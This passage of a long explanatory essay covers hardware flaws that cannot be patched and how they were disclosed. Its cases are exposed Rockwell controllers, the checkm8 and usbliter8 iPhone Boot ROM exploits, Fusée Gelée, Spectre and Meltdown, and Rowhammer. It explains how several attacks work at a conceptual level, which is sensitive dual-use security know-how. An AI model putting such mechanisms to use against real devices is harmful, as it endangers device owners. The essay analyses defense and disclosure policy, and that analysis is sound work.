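The effect of the 2021 warning is difficult to measure. In March 2026 SecurityWeek used Shodan, a search engine for connected equipment, to find nearly 6,000 Rockwell devices on the open internet, but could not tell how many had the flaw. A single count also cannot show whether owners had been disconnecting controllers since 2021. Some may have done so, and an attack that fails because the controller cannot be reached rarely appears in public reports.

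One reading is that the warning was sound and owners ignored it. The advice was certainly good, since disconnecting a controller would have closed both the route that the agencies described in the spring and the one they described in July, even on models without the flaw. Owners also had reminders. Starting in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 controllers made by Unitronics, some of them at water utilities. When the April advisory came out, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered water systems technical help, and CISA offered to scan owners' internet connections for free.

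But some owners may never have received the warning. According to the Government Accountability Office, quoted in PJ Media's *The FBI’s Water Warning Raises a Hard Question for Every Mayor* (2026), the United States has nearly 170,000 water systems, and they spend first on meeting clean-water rules, while cybersecurity is voluntary. Small utilities usually have no staff to secure industrial equipment. Tenable's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), note that some run their plants through consumer remote-access programs such as TeamViewer.

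The person who connected the controller may not work for the utility. The FBI and EPA found that outside firms had set up similar networks for several of the victims, so an attack that worked on one customer might also work on another. In July, the FBI and CISA asked owners to tell their service providers about the attacks, because some providers rely on an internet connection for maintenance and may not be fully aware of the threat. In April the agencies had listed security analysts, engineers, architects and developers as their intended readers, and in July they added the owners of the equipment and the integrators who install it.

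For small water utilities, the second reading fits better, but a large manufacturer with its own security team has less excuse. Nobody can divide the blame exactly without knowing how many victims had seen the earlier warnings.

A patch would have had to reach the same owners through the same channels. A rough comparison is the compromise of up to 50 commercial ships, in which US officials suspect Iranian links. An official told NPR that the intruders had used known vulnerabilities in Fortinet's FortiGate devices, which manage firewalls and private networks. In September the Coast Guard and the FBI had warned the industry that attackers were scanning for "specific, unpatched vulnerabilities". If that wording means that patches existed, many of the ships' operators had not installed them, whereas Logix owners had no patch to install.

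Even a perfect repair of Rockwell's key would not have stopped an intruder with a genuine copy of Studio 5000, or protected a MicroLogix with no password. The missing patch probably mattered less in 2026 than the open connection. Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that by August the attacks had increased support for stricter oversight of utilities and more money for them. Working through contractors may be a quicker way to reach small towns, since a firm that has installed the same insecure setup for a dozen utilities can correct it for all of them.

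## checkm8: a flaw in the iPhone's read-only boot code

Rockwell could offer some of its customers a replacement for the scheme built on the exposed key, but Apple could not replace the first code that an iPhone runs, because the chip factory fixes that code in silicon. On September 27, 2019, a researcher who uses the name axi0mX published checkm8 (read as "checkmate"), a free exploit for a flaw in that code. It affected chips from the A5 to the A11, which included every iPhone from the 4S of 2011 to the X of 2017, many iPads, and some watches and Apple TVs. According to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak*, it was the first public exploit of its kind for an iPhone since 2010.

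### The chain of trust

An iPhone starts up in stages. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that the main processor first runs the Boot ROM, also called SecureROM, a small program in read-only memory. The Boot ROM contains an Apple public key and uses it to check the digital signature on the next program, iBoot. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the phone does not start normally.

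Nothing checks the Boot ROM itself, and the rest of the phone relies on it. Apple can fix iBoot or the kernel with a signed update, but it cannot update the Boot ROM. Fixing the later programs does not help, because an attacker who controls the Boot ROM can skip the signature check and start a different program. Software can mitigate some hardware flaws, such as the processor flaw Spectre, but this attack happens before the phone runs any software that Apple can update.

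The read-only design that made checkm8 permanent also protects iPhone owners. Apple uses it because, if an update could rewrite the boot code, an intruder might rewrite it too, and the change could outlast every reinstallation of iOS. axi0mX, quoted in TechBeacon's *Checkm8 iPhone jailbreak*, defended the design on other grounds: "Can you imagine all the court orders Apple would get?" A government cannot order Apple to weaken code that Apple is unable to change.

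### The error and its limits

The flaw is in Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, which lets a computer reload an iPhone's software over a USB cable. Another researcher, littlelailo, had found the same bug some months before axi0mX's release, and TechBeacon reproduces the explanation. When a transfer begins, the Boot ROM sets aside a block of memory for the incoming data and records the block's address. If the computer announces a transfer, sends nothing and resets the connection, the Boot ROM releases the block, then restarts DFU mode without erasing the recorded address.

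The next data to arrive therefore goes to memory that the phone may be using for something else. Programmers call this a use-after-free error. An attacker who chooses the data carefully can overwrite the records that determine what the processor runs next, and so take control before the phone has checked any signatures.

An attacker must have the phone in hand, connect it to a computer and put it into DFU mode. Restarting the phone removes whatever the attacker changed during the session, as Hatleback, Dormann and Manion explained in the note that CERT/CC published that December. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2019-8900, but they knew of no practical solution. Only replacing the device with one that has a different chip guarantees immunity.

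Taking over the main processor does not unlock the owner's data. From the iPhone 5s on, a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, manages the encryption keys and limits how fast anyone can guess the passcode. *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that in 2013 the firm used the previous Boot ROM exploit to reach user data by trying one passcode after another. On phones with a Secure Enclave, an attacker would need a second exploit to do that.

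The firm also recommended a passcode that included letters, in case someone found that second exploit. A six-digit code has a million possible values. A passcode of eight random lowercase letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion, so it would take far longer to guess if the limit on attempts failed.

The Secure Enclave is less help to an owner who gets the phone back. Dino Dai Zovi, a security researcher quoted by TechBeacon, pointed out that an attacker could alter the running kernel, return the phone and hope that the owner did not restart it. Malicious software could then read files as the owner unlocked them. Restarting the phone is an easy precaution, but owners could not know when they needed it, because according to Trail of Bits it is not possible to detect that someone has used checkm8 on an iPhone. That removes one of the usual benefits of publication. A company could identify its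 vulnerable phones by model number, but could not tell which ones an attacker had tampered with.

### Apple's own patch gave the flaw away

axi0mX found the flaw by studying a repair. In the summer of 2018, Apple corrected a use-after-free error in iBoot's USB code in test versions of iOS 12. Anyone who compared the old and new versions could see what Apple had changed, and the read-only code in existing phones had the same error. 9to5Mac's *New ‘unpatchable’ iOS exploit could lead to permanent jailbreak* quotes axi0mX as saying that the patch was easy to find, though the flaw was hard to exploit on most devices, and that at least a couple of other researchers had probably managed it.

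Apple had also corrected the Boot ROM in its next chip, the A12, which went on sale in September 2018, a year before checkm8 came out. Publishing checkm8 therefore could not get Apple to fix the flaw, since new designs already had the correction and the affected phones could not be patched.

The publicity could in principle have pressured Apple to stop selling the old chips. Apple still sold the iPhone 8, and it had introduced a new iPad with the vulnerable A10 in the same month as checkm8's release. Correcting those products would have required new masks, the templates that print a circuit onto silicon. Trail of Bits thought this unlikely, since Apple had not made a corrected iPhone 4 after the 2010 exploit. Apple replaced the iPhone 8 in April 2020 but sold an iPod touch with the A10 until 2022, so the publicity had little visible effect on its products.

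Publication did change who could use the flaw. Before the release, only Apple and an unknown number of people who had studied its patch could do so. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) warned that criminals, surveillance companies and the firms that unlock phones for the police might already have been using it in secret. Jonathan Levin, a researcher whom iClarified quotes, went further and claimed that the phone-unlocking firms' whole business was based on such flaws. Neither had proof, but people had been able to study Apple's patch for more than a year, and at least two researchers had found the flaw without special access.

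axi0mX said the release was for the benefit of people who jailbreak iPhones, meaning that they remove Apple's restrictions on what software can run, and of security researchers. One of the arguments was about safety. Jailbreaks usually depended on flaws in a particular version of iOS, so people who wanted to keep one put off updating. With a permanent flaw in the hardware, they could install Apple's latest security fixes and still jailbreak the phone. This is a real benefit, though only to a minority of owners, while the owners of every affected phone faced the risk from someone who got hold of it.

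### What people did with it

In November 2019 a group that included axi0mX released checkra1n, a jailbreak built on checkm8 that worked on iPhones from the 5s to the X. It was a "tethered" jailbreak, meaning the user had to run it again from a computer after every restart. Because it relied on a flaw in the Boot ROM, it could keep working after iOS updates that would have blocked an ordinary jailbreak, although its developers still had to adapt it to new versions.

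Checkm8 let security researchers examine the internals of a current version of iOS on an old, inexpensive phone. Shortly before checkm8 was released, Apple had announced that it would lend specially unlocked iPhones to researchers in its own program. People outside that program could now do some of the same work without asking Apple. Malwarebytes expected them to find and report flaws. It is hard to establish how many they reported, because a bug report need not mention the phone used to find the flaw.

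The benefit to the police is easier to document. Within months, Elcomsoft and Cellebrite, which make tools for extracting evidence from phones, had added checkm8 to their products. These tools take over the phone as it starts and copy its storage. Investigators who know the passcode get many files that an ordinary backup leaves out, while those who don't get only the limited data that the phone does not protect with it. When checkm8 came out, Cellebrite's vice president Shahar Tal called it a "forever-day". Its permanence was an advantage for forensic companies because Apple could not close this way in with an update. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* says checkm8 enabled years of forensic extraction and jailbreaking.

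Whether that is good depends on the police force. Malwarebytes noted that police could also use the same capability in abusive investigations, particularly of minorities. It also thought the public might never hear of any malicious use. As with the Basecamp modules, a lack of reports would be only weak evidence that no malicious use had occurred.

In 2020 it became clear that the flaw affected more devices than the 2019 warnings had said. Apple had put a security chip called the T2, a relative of the iPhone's A10, into many Macs. According to Apple, the chain of trust for macOS on those machines begins with the T2's Boot ROM. That October the security consultant Niels Hofmans described how an attacker with physical access could take over the T2 by combining checkm8 with a Secure Enclave flaw found by the Chinese research group Pangu.

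This still did not reveal the contents of an encrypted disk. But the T2 handled a MacBook's keyboard, so an attacker could make it record the owner's password and return later to collect it. Malwarebytes had not included any Macs in its list of affected devices, though it had warned that the list was probably incomplete. A Mac owner who read the list in 2019 would have had little reason to worry about leaving the machine in a hotel room.

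### Fusée Gelée and the value of notice

In 2018, Kate Temkin, a researcher in the console-hacking group ReSwitched, had chosen to tell the manufacturers about a similar flaw before making it public. The flaw was in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch. The chip's recovery mode let a connected computer specify how much data to copy, and the boot code did not check whether that much would fit. If the amount was too large, the data overwrote memory that controlled what the processor did next. Temkin called the exploit Fusée Gelée.

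Nintendo had already sold more than 14 million Switches, and neither Nintendo nor Nvidia could repair them. But once the companies knew about the flaw, they could still fix the consoles that Nintendo had yet to build. The factory can make small corrections to a Tegra chip's boot code by burning them into the chip's fuses, which are microscopic links that can be set only once. Nvidia did not have to redesign the circuit, so corrected consoles were in shops by the summer of 2018. Nintendo went on to sell more than 150 million Switches, and the great majority never had this flaw.

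Notice also gave Nvidia time to warn other manufacturers that used its chips. Temkin had planned to publish in June, but in April someone posted the details anonymously, and she released her account early. Another group, fail0verflow, had found the flaw independently and published its own exploit at almost the same time. In her report, Temkin argued for prompt publication because other people seemed to have an equivalent exploit, including a group that intended to sell it, and publishing the details would at least let owners judge their own risk. Team Xecuter did sell devices that used the flaw, largely to people who wanted to play pirated games, and US prosecutors charged three of its members in 2020.

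An embargo was worthwhile for the Switch flaw because the manufacturers could still change the production line and had not yet done so. Private notice of checkm8 would have achieved much less, because Apple had known of the error for over a year, had corrected its new chips and had decided to keep selling some of the old ones. The two flaws also harm different people. The person breaking into a Switch is usually its owner, and the harm falls on Nintendo and game makers. An exploit that lets owners jailbreak their own iPhones works equally well for a thief or a jealous partner.

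### usbliter8: the next two chips, 2026

When checkm8 came out, Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to a phone with an A12 chip or later. On June 18, 2026, the security company Paradigm Shift published a working Boot ROM exploit for the A12 and A13, which power the iPhone XS, XR and 11 series. The company's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the exploit to an apparent bug in the USB controller, which Apple gets from the chip designer Synopsys.

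The controller stores incoming 8-byte setup packets in a small area of memory. After three of them, it moves its write position back by 24 bytes, to the start. But it also accepts shorter, 4-byte packets. Three of those move the position forward by only 12 bytes, and the controller still moves it back by 24, leaving it 12 bytes before the start. An attacker who repeats this can move the write position further back and overwrite data that the controller should never touch.

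The A11 is unaffected because its USB software resets the position after every packet. The A14 and later chips are also unaffected, because they restrict which memory the controller can write to. The A12 and A13 are vulnerable because they do neither. The A13 was harder to attack because it checks some of the addresses that the processor returns to after finishing a task, but the researchers found a way around this check.

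Like checkm8, usbliter8 requires an attacker to have the phone and put it into DFU mode. The attack then takes less than two seconds, according to Martin's *La faille boot ROM usbliter8 des puces A12 et A13 d'Apple* (2026). Reports disagree about persistence. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) says that a component installed by the exploit survives a restart, while other coverage calls the exploit tethered, meaning that it must be run again after each restart. The researchers did not break the Secure Enclave, but they warned that control of the Boot ROM opens new ways to attack it. Apple replied that the exploit gives no direct access to user data and that newer chips are unaffected, according to TechNadu's *Usbliter8 Exploit Targets Apple SecureROM in Older iPhones, iPhone XS–11*.

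Paradigm Shift had told Apple beforehand and agreed the timing with it. The notice gave Apple time to prepare that reply, but there was nothing to fix in its newer chips, which had been free of the problem since the A14. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a day after publication there was still no CVE identifier and no advisory from Apple or CISA. A company that relied on those sources could not have learned which of its phones were at risk.

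The 2019 advice was sound given what was known then, and the phones it recommended are still immune to checkm8. But new hardware fixes only the flaws its designers knew about. Paradigm Shift's advice in 2026 was again to move to newer hardware, which is expensive for an individual and more so for a newsroom that has to replace every phone.

According to Martin, Magnet Forensics, which makes the GrayKey phone-unlocking tool, sued Paradigm Shift and a former contractor over the exploit on July 7 in a US federal court in Georgia. Magnet claims that the contractor had worked until November 2024 on a secret Magnet tool that exploited the same flaw, and that usbliter8 is substantially identical to that tool. The court granted a preliminary injunction requiring Paradigm Shift to take down its article and code by July 23. MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit* (2026) also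 reports that the company removed the post.

If Magnet's claim is true, at least one supplier of police tools knew about the flaw more than a year and a half before iPhone owners did. That would support what Malwarebytes and Levin suspected about checkm8. The order may protect Magnet's business, but it does little for iPhone owners, because anyone who downloaded the code in the weeks before its removal can still use it.

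## Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer: flaws in processors and memory chips

Apple could not work around checkm8 because the faulty code runs before anything that Apple can update. Flaws in main processors and memory chips are usually easier to work around, because an operating system can change how it uses a faulty chip. The flaw remains in the chip, though, and avoiding it often makes the computer slower. The main examples are Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became public in January 2018, and Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that researchers described in 2014. An attacker can exploit these flaws by running a program on the machine, without physical access to it. Cloud companies are the most exposed because they run programs for many unrelated customers on the same computer.

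### A trace in the cache

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles, so modern processors start on later instructions in the meantime. When they reach a branch, such as "look up this entry if its number is in range", they predict the outcome from earlier branches and continue along that path. This technique, called speculative execution, saves time when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path, so the program's answer is unaffected.

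The processor does not fully undo discarded work, which designers had assumed could not affect security. Data that the discarded instructions fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Cached data arrives sooner, so a program can find out what is in the cache by timing its own reads.

To steal a byte this way, an attacker sets up 256 blocks of memory, one for each value a byte can have, and clears them from the cache. The attacker then gets the processor to read the secret byte speculatively and fetch the block with that number. The processor throws away the byte but leaves the block in the cache. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with the value 84. When they timed a read from each block, only block 84 loaded quickly.

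### Meltdown

In 2017, operating systems mapped the kernel's memory into every program's address space but did not let the program access it. This made switching between the program and the kernel faster. On Linux and macOS, the kernel's mapping covered all of the machine's physical memory, including other programs' data.

Meltdown lets a program read kernel memory that is marked off-limits. The attacker's program tries to read a byte of that memory. Affected Intel chips fetch the byte and begin the next instructions before they finish checking whether the program has permission. Those instructions use the byte's value to choose which of the 256 blocks to fetch into the cache. When the check fails, the processor cancels the work and raises an error, which the attacker's program is prepared to handle, but the block stays in the cache.

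Lipp and colleagues read memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second, with as few as 0.02 percent of the bytes wrong. They recovered passwords saved in Firefox and read the contents of another user's container on the same server. Containers are a lightweight form of isolation that cheaper hosting companies use. The attack worked on Intel designs going back to 2010. It did not leak kernel memory on the AMD and ARM processors they tried, but those chips also executed instructions past an illegal read, so the researchers did not rule out that an improved attack could work on them.

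The remedy was KAISER, a change to the kernel that some of the same researchers had already designed to stop programs from working out where the kernel was in memory. It gives each program an address map that leaves out nearly all of the kernel. The processor still checks permission too late, but the program no longer has a valid address to read from. Linux adopted the idea as kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), and Microsoft and Apple built similar features. Intel's processors need a few small areas of kernel memory to stay in the map, but Lipp and colleagues found no leakage beyond those areas with KAISER. *Fallout* (2019), which describes a later attack on the same family of processors, reports a consensus in universities and industry that KAISER, correctly implemented, stops Meltdown.

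### Spectre

Spectre makes a program leak data that the program is allowed to read, so the attack does not need to break the barrier between a program and the kernel.

Suppose a program holds a list of 16 entries and checks that any requested entry number is below 16 before looking it up. An attacker sends valid numbers until the processor's branch predictor predicts that the check will succeed, then sends a much larger one. While the processor waits for the length of the list to arrive from memory, it proceeds as if the number were valid and reads whatever lies at that distance from the start of the list, which might be a password. If the next instruction uses that value to choose what to fetch, the value leaves a trace in the cache that remains after the check fails.

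In a second version, the attacker trains the part of the processor that predicts where a jump will lead. The victim program then briefly runs a fragment of its own code that the attacker chose because it leaks data. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that Spectre worked on Intel processors, AMD's Ryzen, and Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips. They also wrote JavaScript that read the memory of the browser running it, so in principle visiting a web page could be enough to expose that memory to an attacker.

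KAISER does nothing against this, because the victim reads its own memory. Nor is there one late check to correct. The weakness comes from prediction in general, and any program with a suitable sequence of instructions may be open to it. Closing off the cache would not be enough either. Kocher and colleagues described ways in which discarded work might show up elsewhere, for instance by keeping the processor's multiplier busy, and concluded that almost any observable effect could leak data. A programmer can insert instructions that halt speculation after each check, but putting them everywhere would slow programs severely, and old software would need recompiling. They called all software and microcode countermeasures "stop-gap measures". (Microcode is the low-level code inside a processor, which the manufacturer can partly update.)

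Within months, *Spectre Returns! Speculation Attacks using the Return Stack Buffer* (2018) described an attack through another predictor, which guesses where a program will resume after finishing a subroutine. Disclosing one Spectre attack therefore helps people find others. Defenders need to know about these other attacks, because a browser maker who knew about only one would protect against only that one. But attackers can use the same knowledge to look for more flaws in chips that will be in use for years.

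### Who knew, and when

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. Other researchers found them independently. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but it gave the companies longer because the work was complex. According to Digital Trends, it extended the deadline first to January 3, 2018, and then to January 9.

Intel (2018) explained its choices in a letter to Congress. A core group of companies first developed the mitigations. Intel then gave selected customers, including computer makers and cloud companies, the information they needed to install and test the mitigations, on condition that they kept it confidential until January 9. Intel said it planned to brief governments before that date.

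Staff at Microsoft, Amazon, ARM and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba were among those who had advance notice, according to *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report in Fox Business. Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. The National Security Agency had not known either, according to Rob Joyce, then the White House's top cybersecurity official. Joyent, a smaller cloud company, had not been aware of the flaws, and its chief technology officer complained that others had "a six-month head start". A former NSA employee thought it nearly certain that the Chinese government knew of Intel's talks with its Chinese partners. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had passed on information baseless, and the researchers the Journal interviewed had no evidence of misuse.

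Observers noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw. The Register, a British technology site, wrote about it on January 2, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned. As with checkm8, the fix revealed the flaw. Linux developers work largely in public, so people were almost certain to ask why they were adding a new barrier around the kernel that would slow computers down.

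Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, thought the leak was predictable. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the US Senate that information had begun to appear in November 2017 and that an embargo on something this large was unlikely to last. CERT/CC was not involved in this disclosure before January 3.

### "Replace vulnerable CPU hardware"

CERT/CC had to write its public advice in a hurry. According to VentureBeat (2018), the first version of CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) said that "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware" and described software updates as mitigation. A day later, CERT/CC removed both the advice to replace the processor and the reference to an underlying hardware vulnerability. An Intel spokeswoman pointed VentureBeat to the changes and said CERT/CC had corrected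 "some inaccuracies".

The withdrawn sentence described the flaw largely accurately. In July, Manion told the Senate that most of the vulnerabilities could be fully resolved only with newly designed processors. But the sentence was poor advice, because VentureBeat suggested that there might not yet be a processor made without the flaw, in which case an owner who bought a new one would have wasted their money. CERT/CC could have kept the description and dropped the advice. By removing both, it left owners with less reason to treat the software updates as temporary and to ask about the flaw when they next bought computers.

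### The questions from Congress

On January 24, 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked how the companies had set up the embargo and why they had left out health care organizations, manufacturers and energy companies, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of the seven had told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's response team, about the flaws. The companies said they had followed normal industry practice.

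Intel argued that most industrial control equipment was at low risk because an attacker has to run a program to use these flaws, and this equipment does not run untrusted programs. Intel also wrote that telling the equipment's operators early would not have produced mitigations any faster and would have made a leak more likely.

The argument about risk was reasonable for a controller that runs one fixed program. But Intel considered only whether operators could help develop a mitigation, not whether they needed time to test it. Several of the first updates were faulty. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable, and some AMD machines would not start after a Windows update. An early Meltdown patch for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read kernel memory and take full control of the machine, which was worse than the flaw it was meant to fix. Manion advised operators of industrial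 and safety-critical systems not to install the updates without significant testing, and thought individual users might gain little from them.

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on July 11, the chairman, John Thune, criticized Intel for declining to testify and said that the Chinese company Huawei had also known about the flaws in advance, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Of the companies the committee asked, only IBM reported contacting the US government before January 3, according to MeriTalk. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring suppliers of federal equipment to notify Homeland Security promptly. On July 17, Thune and his House counterpart, Greg Walden, wrote to CERT/CC that poor coordination could increase the risks for companies that must test patches extensively, according to the Senate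 Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" but too concerned with preventing leaks. He would have told more companies and informed the US government, and possibly other governments, sooner. He acknowledged that each additional person told makes a leak more likely, and that a multinational company has to decide which governments to tell when some may use the information for spying. Microsoft already had a program that warned selected governments five days before a disclosure, but this leak came six days early, before that warning was due.

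Nobody could repair the chips, but the embargo gave some companies time to prepare defenses. By January 3, the three main operating systems had at least the beginnings of a defense against Meltdown, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon could say that their cloud customers were largely protected. Their smaller competitors could not say this, because each cloud company had to adapt its own systems and those outside the embargo started months later. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on January 19.

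### What the mitigations cost

Under KPTI, the processor must change address maps whenever a program calls the kernel, for example to read a file. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), which collected measurements of many countermeasures, gives a performance loss of 0 to 2.6 percent for KPTI, depending on how often a program calls the kernel. Early reports suggested a much larger loss, but newer processors can reduce it by labelling the entries in their address caches, so that they do not have to discard those entries at every switch.

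Other defenses had more overhead. Site isolation, which puts each website in its own browser process so that one page cannot read another's data, used 10 to 13 percent more memory. Mitigations for L1TF, a relative of Meltdown that became public in August 2018, had effects ranging from a 3 percent gain, which was probably noise, to a 31 percent loss on a standard set of processor benchmarks.

The average slowdown does not show how much the loss matters to different users. A person writing letters on a laptop is unlikely to notice a loss of 2 percent, but a company that runs its servers near full capacity may have to buy more of them, as Manion pointed out. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, tested scientific computing jobs at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and found a significant slowdown. They also found that the slowdown was hard to avoid on dedicated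 systems where security mattered less. Some owners therefore lost performance to protect against an attack they had little reason to fear.

Some defenses slowed computers less as new processors came out. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, compared several generations of processors and found that corrected hardware had cut the overhead tenfold for work that relies heavily on the operating system, while the overhead for JavaScript had stayed roughly the same. This fits the difference between the two flaws, since a manufacturer can correct Meltdown's late permission check in its next chip, but browsers still have to guard against Spectre in software.

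Full protection can slow a processor too much to be practical. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, argued for a new way of isolating kernel memory. To block several later attacks completely, the processor would have to empty its internal buffers very often and pause other work on the same core, a loss of performance that the speakers called unacceptable in realistic conditions. A factory can unplug a controller that has a forever day, but a cloud company that stopped sharing its processors between customers would lose much of the saving that makes its business possible.

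### Rowhammer: changing memory without touching it

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells lie in rows. Their charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. To read from a row, the chip switches on a wire along it, which slightly disturbs the rows on either side. If a program makes the chip switch on the same wire often enough between two refreshes, cells in the neighbouring rows lose so much charge that some of their bits flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

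The program only has to read its own memory. It never accesses the rows that change, so the usual rules about which memory a program may write to do not stop it.

Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs published the first detailed study of Rowhammer in 2014. They found Rowhammer errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers, eWeek reports. Every module made in 2012 or 2013 had them. In the most sensitive modules, switching on a row 139,000 times was enough to cause an error. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) describes the study as the first scientific account of the phenomenon and its first demonstration on real systems. Intel already knew of the problem by 2012, when it applied for patents on a defense.

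The 2014 study warned that the flaw broke memory protection, but it did not include a full attack. In March 2015, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published two on Google Project Zero's blog. One escaped from Native Client, a sandbox that Google used to run untrusted code in its Chrome browser. The other took control of a Linux computer through its page tables, the records that determine which physical memory a program may use. The attacking program makes the kernel create many page tables, then hammers until a bit flips in one of them. If the flip happens to give the program access to one of its own page tables, the program can rewrite that table to reach any memory in the machine.

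Seaborn and Dullien did not know how many computers were vulnerable, or how many of those could be fixed. They thought that manufacturers might have treated Rowhammer as a reliability problem and assumed that it was too hard to exploit. The exploits showed that this assumption was wrong. Computer makers including Apple issued firmware updates that refreshed memory more often, which gave attackers less time to hammer but did not always prevent the attack. The chip manufacturers hoped that the next generation of memory, DDR4, would solve the problem.

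### A secret defense, and its failures

The defense in DDR4 was Target Row Refresh (TRR), which in principle detects the rows a program is hammering and gives their neighbors an extra refresh. Some major manufacturers advertised their DDR4 chips as free of Rowhammer. According to *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021), none had disclosed how its TRR worked or proved that it was effective.

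As early as 2018, *Nethammer* reported exploitable bit flips on a machine where TRR appeared to be active. *TRRespass* (2020) established that the newer defenses worked entirely inside the memory chips, and that some could track only a few hammered rows at a time. Hammering many rows at once overwhelmed the defenses on 13 of the 42 DDR4 modules tested, including some from each of the three major manufacturers.

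The 29 other modules could have had a sound defense or one with a different weakness. In 2021 researchers from ETH Zurich, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Qualcomm investigated this with Blacksmith, a program that searches for attack patterns automatically. Earlier attacks had hammered their rows evenly, but Blacksmith varied how often, when and how intensively it hammered each one, so the defense kept tracking the wrong rows. It caused bit flips on all 40 DDR4 modules they tested.

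DDR5, the next standard, added a feature called refresh management. The processor's memory controller counts how often a program uses each section of a chip, and when the count gets high, the controller gives the chip time to protect itself. *Self-Managing DRAM* (2022) points out that what the chip does with that time is again undocumented. The standard also includes no proof that this protection is enough. The industry took about seven years after the 2014 study to introduce refresh management.

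For a while DDR5 seemed much more resistant. *ρHammer* (2025), which revived attacks on DDR4 with newer Intel processors, found no effective pattern on its DDR5 machines. But in September 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack on DDR5 modules from SK Hynix. They found that the chips' hidden defense ran in a long repeating cycle and monitored memory less closely during some parts of it. Their program hammered during those parts and corrected its timing whenever it fell out of step with the chip's refreshes. The attack worked on all 15 modules they tested, and on one computer with ordinary settings it took full control in under two minutes.

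| Study | Memory | Modules tested | Modules with bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | DDR3 | 129 | 110 |
| *TRRespass*, 2020 | DDR4 | 42 | 13 |
| Blacksmith, 2021 | DDR4 | 40 | 40 |
| Phoenix, 2025 | DDR5, SK Hynix only | 15 | 15 |

The samples in the table are small and not random, so they cannot show what share of the world's memory is vulnerable. The rise from 13 of 42 to 40 of 40 reflects a better attack, since the DDR4 standard had not changed. A module that passes a test has resisted only the patterns the testers tried. Manufacturers had declared an "unlimited" tolerance for hammering on every module in the ρHammer tests.

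### Did the secrecy help?

Keeping the designs secret probably slowed attackers down. DDR4 went on sale in 2014, and TRRespass appeared in 2020. DDR5 reached ordinary computers in late 2021, and Phoenix followed almost four years later. Attackers who knew the designs could have skipped much laboratory work. There is also little public evidence of criminals using Rowhammer, but they have easier ways to break into a computer and might not need it even if the designs were public.

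But a few years' delay helps less with a memory chip than with a program, because nobody can update the defense inside a module after it is sold. Reverse engineering also turned out to be quite practical. The 2021 study of hidden defenses developed a method called U-TRR, which begins by finding rows that lose their data if they aren't refreshed for a certain time. The researchers hold back the ordinary refreshes, hammer a neighboring row and check whether the weak row has kept its data. If it has, the hidden defense must have refreshed it. With enough repetitions, they can reconstruct the rules the chip follows. *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (2022), a review of the field, judged that the method could uncover almost the whole defense in any DRAM chip.

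Some of the rules were crude. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) used the same method on HBM2, a type of memory stacked in layers for high speed. In the chip it examined, only every 17th refresh command could trigger the defense, and the defense always treated the first row that a program used after such a command as one of the attacker's. An attacker could therefore use a harmless row first as a decoy. Outside reviewers of the written design would very likely have noticed this before production, when the manufacturer could still have changed the defense.

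A defense against Rowhammer does not have to be secret. The 2014 study proposed one that has a small chance of refreshing a row's neighbors each time a program uses the row. An attacker who knows the whole design still cannot predict the refreshes. However, as newer cells become easier to disturb, the chip must make these refreshes more often, which adds overhead. The secret designs were cheaper for manufacturers, and secrecy also kept buyers from comparing them. A company that paid for "Rowhammer-free" memory could not check the claim until academics reverse-engineered the chips. Secrecy delayed attacks for some time, but it mainly protected the manufacturers' claims, and it left owners with defenses that nobody could repair.

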